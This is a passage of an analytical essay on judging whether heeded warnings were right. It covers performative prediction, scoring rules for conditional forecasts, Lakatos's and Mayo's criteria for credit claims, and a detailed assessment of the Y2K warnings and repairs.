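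Acting on a score can harm patients and also improve the score's measured performance. In their example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for patients with the longest expected survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a shorter expected survival and lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. Because these patients now die sooner, the model separates short survivors from long ones more sharply than before. King and Mertens (2023) point out in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a self-fulfilling prediction produces no error signal. A self-negating warning can produce one even when nothing was wrong with the warning.

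A bad score is also inaccurate, so inaccuracy alone does not prove that a score worked. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest two ways to tell a bad score from a successful one. One is to choose at random which hospitals use the model and compare how their patients do, although such a trial is slow and expensive. It also tests the model and the treatment together, so a disappointing result could mean that the predictions were good but the treatment did not work.

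The other is to record how consistently clinicians follow the model's advice. If the score looks too high only on wards that followed the advice, treatment probably explains it. If the score looks equally high on wards that ignored the advice, it is probably wrong. This comparison is the second kind of evidence in the list, and it doesn't need a ward where nobody acted on the warning.

### Performative prediction

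The mistake starts to have consequences when hospitals update their scores with new data. If the hospital with the 13% event rate retrains its score on that figure, doctors using the new score will see these patients rated as low risk.

Machine-learning researchers call such feedback performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative prediction*, use the term for predictions that lead to actions which influence the predicted outcome. In their example of a self-fulfilling prediction, a bank judges that a borrower may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performatively stable if it is calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on it, so that retraining on those outcomes does not change it.

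Suppose that the share of patients the hospital's doctors treat is 2.25 times the announced risk. At an announced risk of 40%, they treat 90% of patients and the event rate is 13%. After the hospital retrains the score, the announced risk is 13%, doctors treat only 29%, and the event rate rises to 31%. The next two rounds give event rates of 19% and 27%, and the rate eventually settles at 24%. A prediction of 24% is stable, like the $6 wheat forecast, but it is much worse for patients, because 239 have the event, compared with 130 under the "inaccurate" score of 40%.

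So accuracy alone is the wrong measure for an evaluator to reward. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) observe in *Performative Prediction* that one of the two ways to do well at this kind of prediction is to steer the people whose behaviour is at issue. A forecaster could improve their score here by persuading the doctors to ignore the warning.

### Paying for conditional forecasts

People deciding how to respond to a warning usually want two conditional forecasts, the chance of harm if they act and the chance if they don't. Rewarding an expert for honest answers to both is difficult.

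An ordinary forecast is easy to score in a way that rewards honesty. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) briefly reviews proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report exactly what they believe. Under the Brier rule, for example, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the risk is 40% expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 40% and a larger one for reporting anything else.

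This stops working when the forecast is also used to choose the action. In a decision market, traders make conditional forecasts and a decision-maker uses them to decide what to do. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the simplest rule, always taking the action with the best forecast, and notes that no scoring rule guarantees honest reports under it. This problem, which Othman and Sandholm had studied earlier, arises because only one action is ever tried. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) sets out a model by Chen and Kash in which the expert gives probabilities for every action, but the score depends on the action chosen and its outcome.

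Suppose an expert believes that a town has a 95% chance of flooding without a new embankment and a 50% chance with one. If she reports both forecasts honestly, the council builds the embankment and her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she instead claims that the risk with the embankment is 99%, the council doesn't build it. Her penalty then depends on her 95% forecast, and its expected value is about 0.05. She scores better by talking the council out of the embankment, because a nearly certain flood is easier to predict and nobody will test her false 99% forecast.

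Chen and colleagues showed that honest forecasting can again be the expert's best strategy if every action keeps some chance of being taken. Suppose the council follows the forecasts with probability 0.9, does the opposite with probability 0.1, and divides the penalty by the probability of the action it took. The expert's expected penalty is now about 0.30 if she is honest and 0.54 if she lies. Dividing by the probability is the same method as weighting the untreated patients, and it also requires some cases of each action.

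The drawback is that the council must sometimes leave the town without an embankment that it thinks it should build. It could cut the chance of this to one in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply the penalty by a thousand on the rare occasions when the penalty applied. No government would or should run such a lottery for a hazard that threatens a whole country.

### Checking the theory's earlier predictions

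To identify a self-defeating prediction, Harel asks whether the same theory predicted the same variable correctly in an earlier period. Most definitions depend instead on what would have happened if nobody had heard the prediction, which nobody can observe. In Harel's version of the wheat case, the economist first tests his theory in private, and its price predictions come true. Only the prediction that growers hear and react to turns out false.

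Harel calls a theory self-defeating, relative to such predictions and the people who react to them, if four things hold:

- the earlier predictions were true and the later one was false;
- people believed the later one;
- their belief explains their reaction;
- their reaction was enough to make the prediction false.

An investigator can work out what the theory implied for past years and compare that with the records. If the theory was wrong about those years as well, it was probably bad all along, and blaming the growers is just an excuse.

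This is a useful test of an excuse, but it leaves more guesswork than Harel suggests. The last condition is still a claim about causes. Suppose foreign buyers enter the market in the same season that growers cut their planting. The theory had a good record, people reacted to it, and their reaction was enough to raise the price. Yet the foreign demand might have falsified the forecast even if the growers had planted as usual. A good record shows that the theory used to work, but one must still argue that it would have kept working.

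The check also needs a record of earlier forecasts, and the first warning of a new kind of disaster has none. Its author can point to years without a disaster, as the theory predicted, but those years are weak evidence because almost every rival theory predicted the same. In his snow leopard example, Harel cites no earlier forecasts of extinction that came true, so the example has not passed his test.

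How much a track record supports a warning depends largely on which variable the record covers. The physicist in Harel's asteroid story may be issuing the first warning of a catastrophic collision, but the theory behind it predicts where bodies will be, and astronomers have checked predictions of that kind for centuries. A warning about a new technology or a new disease rarely has such a closely related record to support it.

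### When one world faces one hazard once

If a hazard threatens everyone at once and everyone benefits from the response, there is no unprotected group for comparison, and there are no places that acted to different degrees. Even without a response, a single outcome would not be enough to distinguish a good probability from a bad one. If no disaster occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance has done only slightly better than one who gave it 30%, since the first gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.7.

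The time before the response took effect still provides some evidence. Suppose people are warned of a 20% chance of disaster each year, and the response takes three years to work. If the warning is correct, the chance of getting through those years unharmed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about one in two. Three years without a disaster are then mild evidence against the warning, because the response was not yet working and can't explain them.

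Intermediate predictions can provide stronger evidence. Suppose a glaciologist warns that a lake behind a wall of ice will burst and flood a valley. Under her theory, there is a 90% chance that the lake will rise by a stated amount within a year and, independently, a 90% chance that the ice will thin by a stated amount. Under her critics' theory, each has a 30% chance. Both things happen, and engineers then drain the lake. Someone who began with 10% confidence in her theory should now have 50% confidence, because each observation was three times as likely under her theory as under her critics'.

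But the thinned ice never had to hold a full lake. An observer who thinks that such ice nearly always gives way will put the chance that there would have been a flood at almost 50%, and one who thinks that it gives way one time in ten will put it at about 5%. Observations in the valley can no longer settle that disagreement, but the observers could still load blocks of similar ice in a laboratory until the blocks break, which would let them repeat at least one part of the event.

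## Testing the claim that action prevented the disaster

C41 Magazine's *Keeping Elephants Away* retells a story that the psychologist Paul Watzlawick told in 1983. A man claps his hands every ten seconds and, when asked why, says he is scaring away the elephants. When told that there aren't any elephants here, he answers, "Exactly." The man is making a credit claim, because he says that his action kept the harm away.

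Suppose a farmer next to a wildlife reserve claps all night in her maize field, and no elephant comes in. If a visitor tells her that there are no elephants, she can also answer "Exactly". So far she has the same evidence as the man in the story. But there is fresh dung along her fence, a neighbour who slept through the night lost his crop, and elephants ate a third of hers when she was ill last month. The man in the story has no such evidence, and if he stopped clapping, there would still be no elephants. His claim explains why there are none, but nothing else that follows from it turns out to be true.

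### A hard core and a protective belt

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to give a general account of when scientists may keep a theory after one of its predictions fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes his method as a radical revision of Popper's criterion for separating science from non-science. Popper wanted scientists to specify in advance what would refute their theory, and to give it up if that happened. Lakatos thought that good scientists often don't do this, and that they are often right not to.

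Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, gave his own example of Duhem's problem. Astronomers use a radio telescope to track satellites around a distant star, and the positions they report contradict the best theory of gravity. They calculated those positions using a theory of radio optics, so either theory could be wrong. Similarly, when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, either the hazard was never real or the response worked. A Bayesian divides the blame according to prior probabilities, but Lakatos would rather have scientists try replacing each part in turn and see which replacement leads to a discovery.

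Lakatos (1978) argued in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* that we should judge research programmes, which are series of theories that share a "hard core". In Newton's programme, the hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The programme also has a "protective belt" of other assumptions, such as how the atmosphere bends light and how many planets there are. If a planet strays from its predicted path, Newtonians keep the core and revise the belt, for example by proposing an unknown planet and calculating its mass and position.

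Such a revision is theoretically progressive if it predicts a novel fact, which for Lakatos meant one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even ruled out. It is also empirically progressive if observations confirm some of its new predictions. Proposing the unknown planet meets the first condition once astronomers can calculate where to look for it, and the second once they see it. A revision that fails either condition is degenerating. Lakatos required new predictions at every step of a programme, but confirmed ones only occasionally. He gave no credit for easy successes, such as one more dropped stone falling, and another day without elephants is just as easy a success.

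Lakatos's standard example of degeneration was Marxism. Marx's theory predicted that the working class would become poorer in absolute terms. Living standards rose instead, and Marxists explained the rise with a theory of imperialism that Lakatos said they had cooked up after the event. A defender could reply that the prediction negated itself. Merton suggested something like this in 1936, arguing that socialist agitation had helped workers to organise and so slowed the impoverishment that Marx expected. That reply is a credit claim, and historians can test it. If it is true, wages should have risen less in industries where workers heard the same warnings but did not organise.

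### Three senses of ad hoc

Scientists use "ad hoc" as a general criticism of a revision made only to save a theory. Lakatos distinguished three faults that such a revision can have. If the three unrepaired dams of the same design all survive and the engineer still insists that the design is defective, the engineer's revision could have any of these faults.

1. He says that something must have protected the other three dams. This revision predicts nothing that the old theory did not. Lakatos's example was Galileo's idea that objects on Earth naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing that the theories of the time had allowed.
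2. He says that a layer of clay under the three dams stops the seepage. That is a new prediction, but drillers find no clay. A theory of radiation that Bohr, Kramers and Slater proposed in 1924 had this fault, since all its new predictions failed.
3. He credits clay at the first dam, mild winters at the second and a diligent caretaker at the third, and all three explanations check out. But he found them one at a time, and nothing in his theory told him to look for them. Lakatos put Planck's radiation formula of 1900 in this class, and noted that Planck himself found it arbitrary.

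The third fault is the hardest to recognise because the person making the excuses can point to real successes. Lakatos thought a good programme includes a plan, which he called its positive heuristic, for how to develop the theory and which difficulties to expect. Newton knew that his first model, with a single planet circling a fixed sun, was false, and he knew roughly what he would have to add. Similarly, a theory about seepage gives an engineer a reason to investigate clay but not caretakers.

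### When old evidence counts as new

Lakatos at first defined a novel fact as one that nobody yet knew. The economist John Maynard Keynes had already objected to giving such facts special weight. He argued that the probability of a theory given some evidence depends on the theory and the evidence, not on which came first.

Lakatos's first definition also gives an awkward result for Copernicus's system. Copernicus published it in 1543, but observers did not confirm the phases of Venus, which it implied, until the 1610s. By that definition, the system had produced no novel facts for some seventy years, and astronomers abandoned it for a new physics almost as soon as the phases were confirmed.

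Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos on the Copernican case, proposed a different test, which Lakatos accepted, based on whether the theorist used the fact in designing the theory. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein did not design his theory around that anomaly, so the theory gained strong support from explaining it. Copernicus's theory gains support in the same way from the fact that planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards across the sky. This follows directly from his simplest model, in which the Earth also moves, whereas astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to adjust their models to reproduce it. John Worrall defended a similar rule, under which a fact used to construct a theory cannot also confirm it.

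By this standard, the absence of the disaster never supports the claim that action prevented it, because people make that claim to explain the absence. But old records can support it. If the dam's previous owner measured the seepage for twenty years, those measurements are a fair test of the engineer's claim, provided the engineer did not consult them before making it. Old records are useful here because people usually start arguing about a heeded warning only after most of the evidence is old.

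### What a credit claim has to predict

Someone who says "it did not happen because we acted" should be able to name other things that ought to be true if the claim is. There are four main kinds. For the dam they would be:

- Faults found during the repair. When the contractor drills into the foundation, the drill should bring up loose, washed-out soil.
- Worse results where people did less. Dams of the same design with less cement, or none, should leak more and fail more often.
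- Intermediate quantities that follow the response. The flow of water at the foot of the dam should drop soon after the cement goes in, and drop further where the contractor used more.
- Harm that returns when the response lapses. If the cement washes out, the flow should rise again.

The claim that action prevented the disaster needs evidence about both the hazard and the remedy. Faults in the foundation are evidence about the hazard, while a drop in the flow is mostly evidence about the remedy.

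Each prediction can also come true even if the claim is false. Drillers may find some loose soil under any old dam, so they need to know how much there is under sound ones. Seepage also falls in a dry year, but a dry year would not make it fall at four dams in turn, each time in the week after the cement went in.

If the harm returns when a response lapses, that is often the most convincing evidence that the response prevented it, because the same dam, for example, can be compared with and without the response. But responsible people do not let a response lapse just to see what happens, and some responses, such as defusing a bomb, cannot lapse. Whether the harm should return therefore depends on how the response is supposed to have worked, which the person claiming credit has to explain.

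More exact predictions also make a stronger test. Lakatos quoted the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had noticed that better measurements usually make it harder for a theory in physics to pass a test, but easier for one in psychology. Physicists tend to predict an amount, while psychologists often predict only that one group will score higher than another. With enough data almost any two groups differ, so even a worthless theory has about an even chance of picking the right direction. "Places that did less had more trouble" is a weak prediction of this kind. If the engineer says beforehand that half the cement will leave twice the flow, and is right, that is much stronger evidence.

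Lakatos admitted a loophole in his definitions, the "tacking paradox". The man who claps to keep elephants away could add to his theory that the 8.15 train will be late tomorrow, although nothing in the theory implies it. If the train is late, his expanded theory has made a new prediction that was confirmed. To exclude such additions, Lakatos had to require that the parts of a theory be connected by more than the word "and". For a credit claim, the mechanism named in the warning can provide that connection. For example, the engineer's explanation of seepage implies that there will be less water at the foot of the dam.

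### Conditions that appear after the deadline

Critics are right to be suspicious when a forecaster adds "unless people act" only after the prediction has failed. But if Keynes was right that it does not matter whether a theory is proposed before or after the evidence is found, it is not obvious why it should matter when the forecaster added the condition.

The date on which the engineer names his excuse matters because it affects how many he can choose from. Suppose he could plausibly credit any of ten kinds of event with saving the dam, such as a drought, a new drainage channel or a change of management. Suppose also that each has a 20% chance of happening within ten years, independently of the others and of whether the foundation is defective. If he names one in advance, he has a 20% chance of being able to cite it later. If he waits until the ten years are over, the chance that at least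 one has happened is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. He would then very likely have an excuse whether or not the foundation was defective, so having one is very weak evidence about the dam.

A condition stated late can still be legitimate. The engineer may not have thought of cement when he gave his warning, but he said the danger came from water passing under the wall, so anyone could have deduced that sealing the ground would reduce it. A critic can check this by showing the original warning to a second engineer, who doesn't know what happened to the dam, and asking which events in a list would have reduced the danger. If the second engineer picks the cement and not the change of management, the condition was already implicit in the warning. This is much easier to establish if the warning is dated.

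### Severe tests

Mayo's idea of a severe test explains what is wrong with the man's evidence more directly than Lakatos's criteria do. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. In January the man could predict that no elephant will appear in February. The prediction would be about days he had not used to form his theory, and it would come true. But it would not support his theory, because no elephant was going to appear whether he clapped or not.

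The same is true when no disaster follows a heeded warning. If the dam never had the defect, it had a 98% chance of lasting ten years without repair, so the claim that the repair saved it would almost certainly have "passed" despite being false.

However, the absence of a disaster can be evidence about a remedy once other evidence has shown that the hazard was real and likely to strike within the period. If divers have established that the foundation was defective, an unrepaired dam would have had only a 20% chance of standing for ten years. Surviving that long is then a fairly demanding test of the cement, although a dam with a useless repair would still pass it one time in five.

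Severity and Zahar's test of novelty usually lead to the same judgement of evidence, but they can differ, and Mayo does not accept novelty as a general requirement. An inspector with no theory might open up a foundation, see a hole the size of a car, and conclude that the hole is there. The observation fails Zahar's test, because she built her hypothesis entirely from it. But it tested the hypothesis severely, because she would not have seen the hole if it had not been there. Severity seems the better guide here. Using the evidence to form a hypothesis is a problem when the person could have made some hypothesis fit whatever turned up, as with the ten excuses.

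### What Lakatos's method leaves undecided

Lakatos's method works best on a long series of theories. He called it a category mistake to describe a single theory as scientific or unscientific. The engineer's case contains only one revision, from "this dam will collapse" to "this dam would have collapsed without the repair". A critic can ask whether that revision led to new predictions, but one revision is too few to establish a trend.

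Under Lakatos's definitions, the theories in a programme must share a hard core, so critics are wrong when they lengthen the series by adding unrelated failed prophecies of doom, as they sometimes do. Ten earlier failed warnings from the same engineer about the same design would be anomalies for a theory about how one firm seals foundations, but a failed forecast of famine would not.

Lakatos's method also sets no time limit for giving up on a degenerating programme. Thomas Kuhn said Lakatos had to give criteria that people could use at the time. Paul Feyerabend argued that without a time limit the standards were "verbal ornaments", since a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. Lakatos replied that they had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do. In his view, scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival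 has overtaken it, as long as they don't deny its poor record. He added that journals should refuse to publish their papers and foundations should refuse them money.

This is a reasonable answer for scholars, who can wait. By Lakatos's own account, the kinetic theory of heat seemed to lag behind its rival for decades before overtaking it in 1905. A dam owner who must decide this spring whether to pay for a second round of cement cannot wait decades, and needs the advice that Lakatos declined to give.

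Giving that advice requires estimating the probability of the harm and comparing it with the cost, and Lakatos does neither. He agreed with Popper that under very general conditions every scientific theory has a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. That argument applies to general theories and doesn't settle how likely a particular dam is to collapse, but Lakatos offers no way to derive that likelihood from a programme's record. He also conceded that his rules are only those of a game unless one adds a principle connecting success in the game with truth.

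The omission can be expensive. Suppose the engineer's programme is degenerating badly, but the owner still thinks the defect adds two percentage points to the chance of a $100 million flood. A repair that removes 95% of that extra risk is worth up to $1.9 million, so the owner should buy it for $500,000 even if he thinks poorly of the engineer's theory.

### Where the two approaches part

A Bayesian and a follower of Lakatos will often agree. Neither gives the warning credit for a quiet decade that the repair would have secured anyway. Both give a theory credit when it correctly predicts something that rival theories made unlikely, which in a Bayesian calculation means a high likelihood ratio.

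A Bayesian and a follower of Lakatos can disagree about excuses. Suppose the engineer says that clay protected the three unrepaired dams, and assume that clay, if present, lies under all three and makes a defective dam as safe as a sound one. The probability of a defect was 37% before anyone looked at those dams, and their survival cut it to 0.5%. If geologists had already put the chance of clay in those valleys at 5%, that figure rises to about 3%, and if they had put it at 50%, it rises to 23%. The Bayesian accepts the excuse to the extent that it was already plausible. The follower of Lakatos gives no credit for it, however plausible it was, until someone drills to check for clay.

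Suppose the drillers then find clay under all three dams and none under the repaired one. Lakatos admired the way Newtonians turned each new difficulty into a victory for their programme, and by his criteria the engineer has done the same. The Bayesian returns the probability of a defect to 37%, its value before the three dams survived, because with clay beneath them they would have stood whether or not the builders had sealed them badly. The Bayesian has the stronger case. The engineer has shown that his critics' best evidence was worthless, but clay is no more likely to lie under badly sealed dams than under good ones, so finding it is no new reason to believe in the defect. If the drillers also find clay under the repaired dam, the cement probably did not prevent a disaster.

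## Scoring the Y2K warnings

When computer memory was expensive, programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of a year, and few of them expected their programs to last until 2000. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), published by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem ten months before the deadline, gives the example of a program that calculates the time from July 1998 to July 2005. The answer is seven years, but a program that subtracts 98 from 05 gets −93. If a bank's computer then uses −93 to calculate the interest on a loan, the interest is wrong.

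This was the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. A program that made the mistake might crash, print obvious nonsense, or keep producing wrong answers that looked right. The committee thought a crash was better than a hidden error, because somebody would notice it and repair the program. Programmers could find the fault in the code, so nobody seriously disputed that it existed, but people disagreed about how much damage it would do.

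### Three warnings with one deadline

People who speak of "the Y2K warning" may mean any of three:

1. Embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pipelines and power stations, would fail together at midnight and bring down the services that depend on them.
2. Large organisations would suffer serious failures in the old programs that ran their payrolls, bills and benefits.
3. Countries and small firms that had done little to prepare would suffer severe disruption.

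The Senate committee called talk of the death of civilization greatly exaggerated. It thought a long nationwide blackout unlikely, but considered local and regional power cuts a distinct possibility. It took failures in business systems more seriously, saying they would generally make an organisation lose some or all of its control over critical work such as making payments.

The committee cited figures on the unprepared from Gartner, a consultancy that collected data from 15,000 companies and public bodies in 87 countries. Gartner predicted what share of organisations in each country would have at least one "mission-critical" failure, meaning one that stops the business, endangers health, or loses a lot of revenue or customers. It expected a typical failure of this kind to last at least three days and cost between $20,000 and $3.5 million to fix.

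| Organisations expected to have a critical failure | Countries in the group include |
|---|---|
| 15% | Australia, Canada, the UK, the US |
| 33% | Brazil, France, Italy, Spain |
| 50% | Germany, India, Japan, Poland |
| 66% | China, Indonesia, Nigeria, Russia |

The outlook for small American firms was also poor. According to a survey by their trade federation, two-fifths of them knew about the problem and planned to do nothing before 2000. The federation's researcher, William Dennis, thought more than 330,000 firms risked closing until someone fixed their computers.

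Gartner's forecast included a mechanism, a date, a size and a ranking of who would suffer most, which is more than most disaster warnings include. But the committee admitted that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January, because "the data simply does not exist". Experts also disagreed about which countries were unprepared. The computer scientist Howard Rubin rated Germany and Japan as further along than Italy, while Gartner expected them to have more failures than Italy.

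### What the repairs cost

In early 1999 the Senate committee cited two forecasts of Y2K's worldwide cost, $600 billion from Gartner and over $1.6 trillion from the software analyst Capers Jones. Jones's figure included more than $300 billion for lawsuits and damages.

Later estimates were lower. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, used a Commerce Department figure of about $100 billion for the United States and a *Newsweek* journalist's estimate of $500 billion for the world. It also noted estimates by the research firm IDC of $134 billion for the United States and $320 billion for the world. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Thomas (2017) put the world total at $300 billion to $500 billion but conceded that the evidence for this range was poor.

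The Australian government put the cost of Y2K work for the whole country at A$12 billion. The economist Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, suspected this was too high, because the federal government's own programme cost only A$544 million and was more systematic than most.

Even an accurate total of Y2K spending would not give the true cost of the response. Many firms replaced old computers a few years earlier than they otherwise would have, so they would have spent part of the money anyway. Some of the money was wasted. Thomas says that suppliers forced customers into needless upgrades, and that some refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

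### Quiggin's case against the repairs

John Quiggin published doubts about Y2K in 1998 and 1999, so his criticism is not based only on hindsight. He accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems, but argues that organisations wasted most of the money they spent specifically on Y2K.

He begins with how people live with unreliable computers. Software has always had bugs, so engineers who cannot tolerate a failure build an independent backup or make the system fail safely, as when the gates at a level crossing drop shut if the power goes off. Programmers also knew that date calculations often go wrong. Every leap year since the 1960s must have produced wrong dates, yet hardly anyone outside the computer rooms had heard of them. Changing the battery in a device with an embedded chip resets its clock, so a device that could not work without the right date would have failed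 long before 2000.

Quiggin then tests the warning against Gartner's own figures. Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, because many programs process future dates and many organisations start their financial year before January. It expected another 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of that year. On those figures, there should have been about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. But nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero, even if all repair work stopped.

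This argument is good but has limits. By the rule of three, which doctors use to estimate the risk of complications they have not yet seen, a year with no critical failures is compatible with an average of up to three, which would mean up to about six in 2000. That is still far below Gartner's forecast. A bigger problem is that 1999 mainly tested financial programs, which use future dates, while a factory controller may use only today's date. Many owners had also already repaired the programs that were due to fail first. Quiggin replies that some of the organisations that entered their 2000 financial year in 1999 were poorly prepared and still had no significant trouble.

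Quiggin's strongest evidence comes from countries that did little. Italy's Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even those repairs inadequate. A British business group told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Eastern Europe, Quiggin says, ignored the problem almost entirely. None of these places suffered serious disruption, though an Australian government report found a minor error in Slovenia, where a weekly magazine carried the wrong date.

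Small firms also reported few faults. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, explained that firms tend not to report faults that they fix quickly. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches, and the public knew about almost none of them. Quiggin concludes that these firms had successfully "fixed on failure", meaning they waited for faults to appear and then repaired them. He thinks large organisations should have done the same for everything except a few critical systems.

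Quiggin attributes the overspending to incentives. A manager who recommended fixing systems only after they failed would get little thanks for saving money, and could expect blame and a lawsuit if anything broke. Recommending that everything be repaired carried almost no risk for a manager, because people would credit the repairs if nothing happened. Quiggin adds that the English-speaking countries, which spent the most, also rely heavily on lawsuits to assign blame. This plausibly explains why organisations might overreact, but they would have had the same incentives if the danger had been as great as they feared.

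### Embedded chips

The best evidence about embedded chips comes from engineers' tests, and the response to the warnings did not erase it. According to the Senate committee's final report, experts projected in late 1998 and early 1999 that 2–3% of the chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Thomas cites a British government estimate that the world had about 7 billion embedded systems in 1996. At that count, the lower rate implies about 70,000 faulty systems, rather than at least 140 million.

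The rate was much higher among complicated devices. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. Only about three of those (4%) had a fault that would matter in 2000, but the faults were worth finding because Kraft treated all its controllers as critical to quality or safety.

An accident in 1996 shows that Quiggin's argument about batteries is too sweeping. A program that controlled an aluminium smelter in New Zealand could not handle the 366th day of a leap year. According to the Senate committee, all 660 process-control computers stopped at midnight on New Year's Eve, and a plant in Tasmania shut down two hours later. An international Y2K body, which Thomas quotes, said instead that the Tasmanian staff were warned and overrode the fault by hand. In both accounts, an industrial system depended on the date and had run without trouble until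 that day.

Such failures would not necessarily have brought down a country. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor computers to 1 January 2000 in a test, they couldn't recognise the date, so they shut the reactor down. That would have been expensive in midwinter, but shutting down is a safe way for a reactor to fail. Britain's Rapier missile had a more dangerous fault, which would have stopped it from firing at attacking aircraft.

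The tests indicate that there were far too few faulty chips to cause a general collapse, so the warning of one was wrong about the hazard, and repairs cannot be credited with preventing it. The lesser claim, that a few devices had dangerous faults, was right.

Whether the fear was reasonable depends on when it was held. Engineers recognised the danger from embedded chips only in 1997, when nobody knew how many were faulty. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, describes a January 2000 conference where an annoyed audience member asked Joe Weiss, of the American electricity industry's research institute, why he hadn't told people that the grid would work. Weiss replied that he had been fairly confident but could not be sure that he and his colleagues had missed nothing. A small probability of disaster was a fair estimate in 1997, and it justified paying for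 tests. Confident predictions of collapse were never justified, and the test results of late 1999 gave them no support.

### Old business systems

The warning about old programs has a much better record. Failures began years before the deadline, as the theory implied they should. The Senate committee cites a survey of 128 large American companies by the consultancy Cap Gemini, in which 7% had had a Y2K problem by December 1997 and 37% by March 1998. About one in ten shop terminals for Visa cards could not handle a card that expired in 2000, so Visa asked its banks to temporarily stop issuing such cards.

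Testing revealed more errors. Thomas led Deloitte's Y2K services, so he had first-hand knowledge but also an interest in believing the work was worthwhile. He says his consultants found an error in BP's oil platform systems that would have caused significant disruption, and that BP told them this discovery alone justified its whole Y2K programme. When staff at London's Millennium Dome moved the system clock past midnight, error messages scrolled off the screen faster than anyone could read them. Many errors found in testing may be trivial, but the card terminals had already failed in real shops.

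Repairers also missed some faults, and the worst of these is a strong argument against fixing on failure. Nine British hospitals used a program called PathLAN to help estimate a pregnant woman's risk of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome. The estimate depends on the mother's age, which the program got wrong from January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results, including women at high risk who were told they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusually high number of babies were being born with the syndrome.

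Fixing on failure works only if people notice the failure in time. It suits a video shop whose computer charges a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for a century, as one did in New York State, but not a medical program whose wrong answers look right. Quiggin's exception for critical systems might have covered PathLAN, but only if the hospitals had recognised beforehand that its date arithmetic was critical.

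Repairing everything also had dangers. The Pentagon lost its ability to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours on New Year's Eve, which Thomas attributes to a botched Y2K repair.

Faults found beforehand, and at least one case of harm where nobody made the repair, thus support the claim that repairs prevented serious failures in large organisations. A cheap repair called windowing provides a further test. Programmers left the two-digit years alone and set the program to read, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. If nobody revised a program with that window, it should have started misreading dates again in 2020.

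Quiggin keeps to his general view in *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years after the event, but he agrees that it was important to fix systems such as GPS. He also agrees that the repairs were a success for programmers in big organisations with critical systems that needed correct dates.

The hazard was real and the remedy worked. It is much less clear how much harm the repairs prevented, because nearly all large organisations with old programs repaired them, at least in the countries that kept the best records. These organisations had a quiet January, but we can infer almost nothing from that about what would have happened without the repairs.

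### The countries and firms that did little

Gartner's prediction about the unprepared was the best test of the Y2K warnings because it was numerical, made in advance, and concerned the places where repairs could least explain a low number of failures. If a third of Italian organisations had lost a critical system for three days, people around the world would have noticed.

They clearly did not, and the Senate committee admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested four reasons. Outsiders had known little about how computerised or well prepared other countries were. They had underestimated how much repair work people did in the last two months of 1999. They had also underestimated the influence of multinational companies on the countries where they operated. Finally, the contingency plans of the late starters, such as running equipment by hand, had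 worked better than expected.

The evidence for these explanations varies in quality. Umpleby tells the best-known story, in which Italy's Y2K coordinator began checking with the main utilities and they told him, "It's been fixed." Umpleby writes that the explanation "seems to be" that multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and key businesses without anyone telling the government. He does not say which companies did this or what they repaired.

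The story dates from before the event, though, so it is not simply an excuse made afterwards. In the autumn of 1999, by Umpleby's account, American officials asked multinationals why they were so calm about conditions abroad, and the companies replied that they had worked with the local utilities, which were in good shape. By November the government expected very few significant disruptions anywhere, and it decided against evacuating Americans or sending large stocks of emergency supplies overseas. Quiggin also noticed that governments were quietly dropping their evacuation plans, but he took it as a sign that they no longer believed in the threat.

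There is better evidence that late starters could work more cheaply. Thomas says that repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and that automated tools eventually cut this to a few cents. Once a supplier had corrected a product, all its customers could use the correction. Umpleby adds that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused most concern in power grids, pipelines and water networks. Engineers who started early published their findings, so those who started later could replace only the vulnerable equipment.

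Italy did prepare for Y2K, though less than the United States and perhaps much less. Thomas quotes an international comparison that used telephone lines as a rough measure of how computerised a country was. In 1999, Y2K spending came to about $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. The gap was probably wider over the whole decade, since Americans had started earlier, but falling prices meant that Italians got more work for each dollar.

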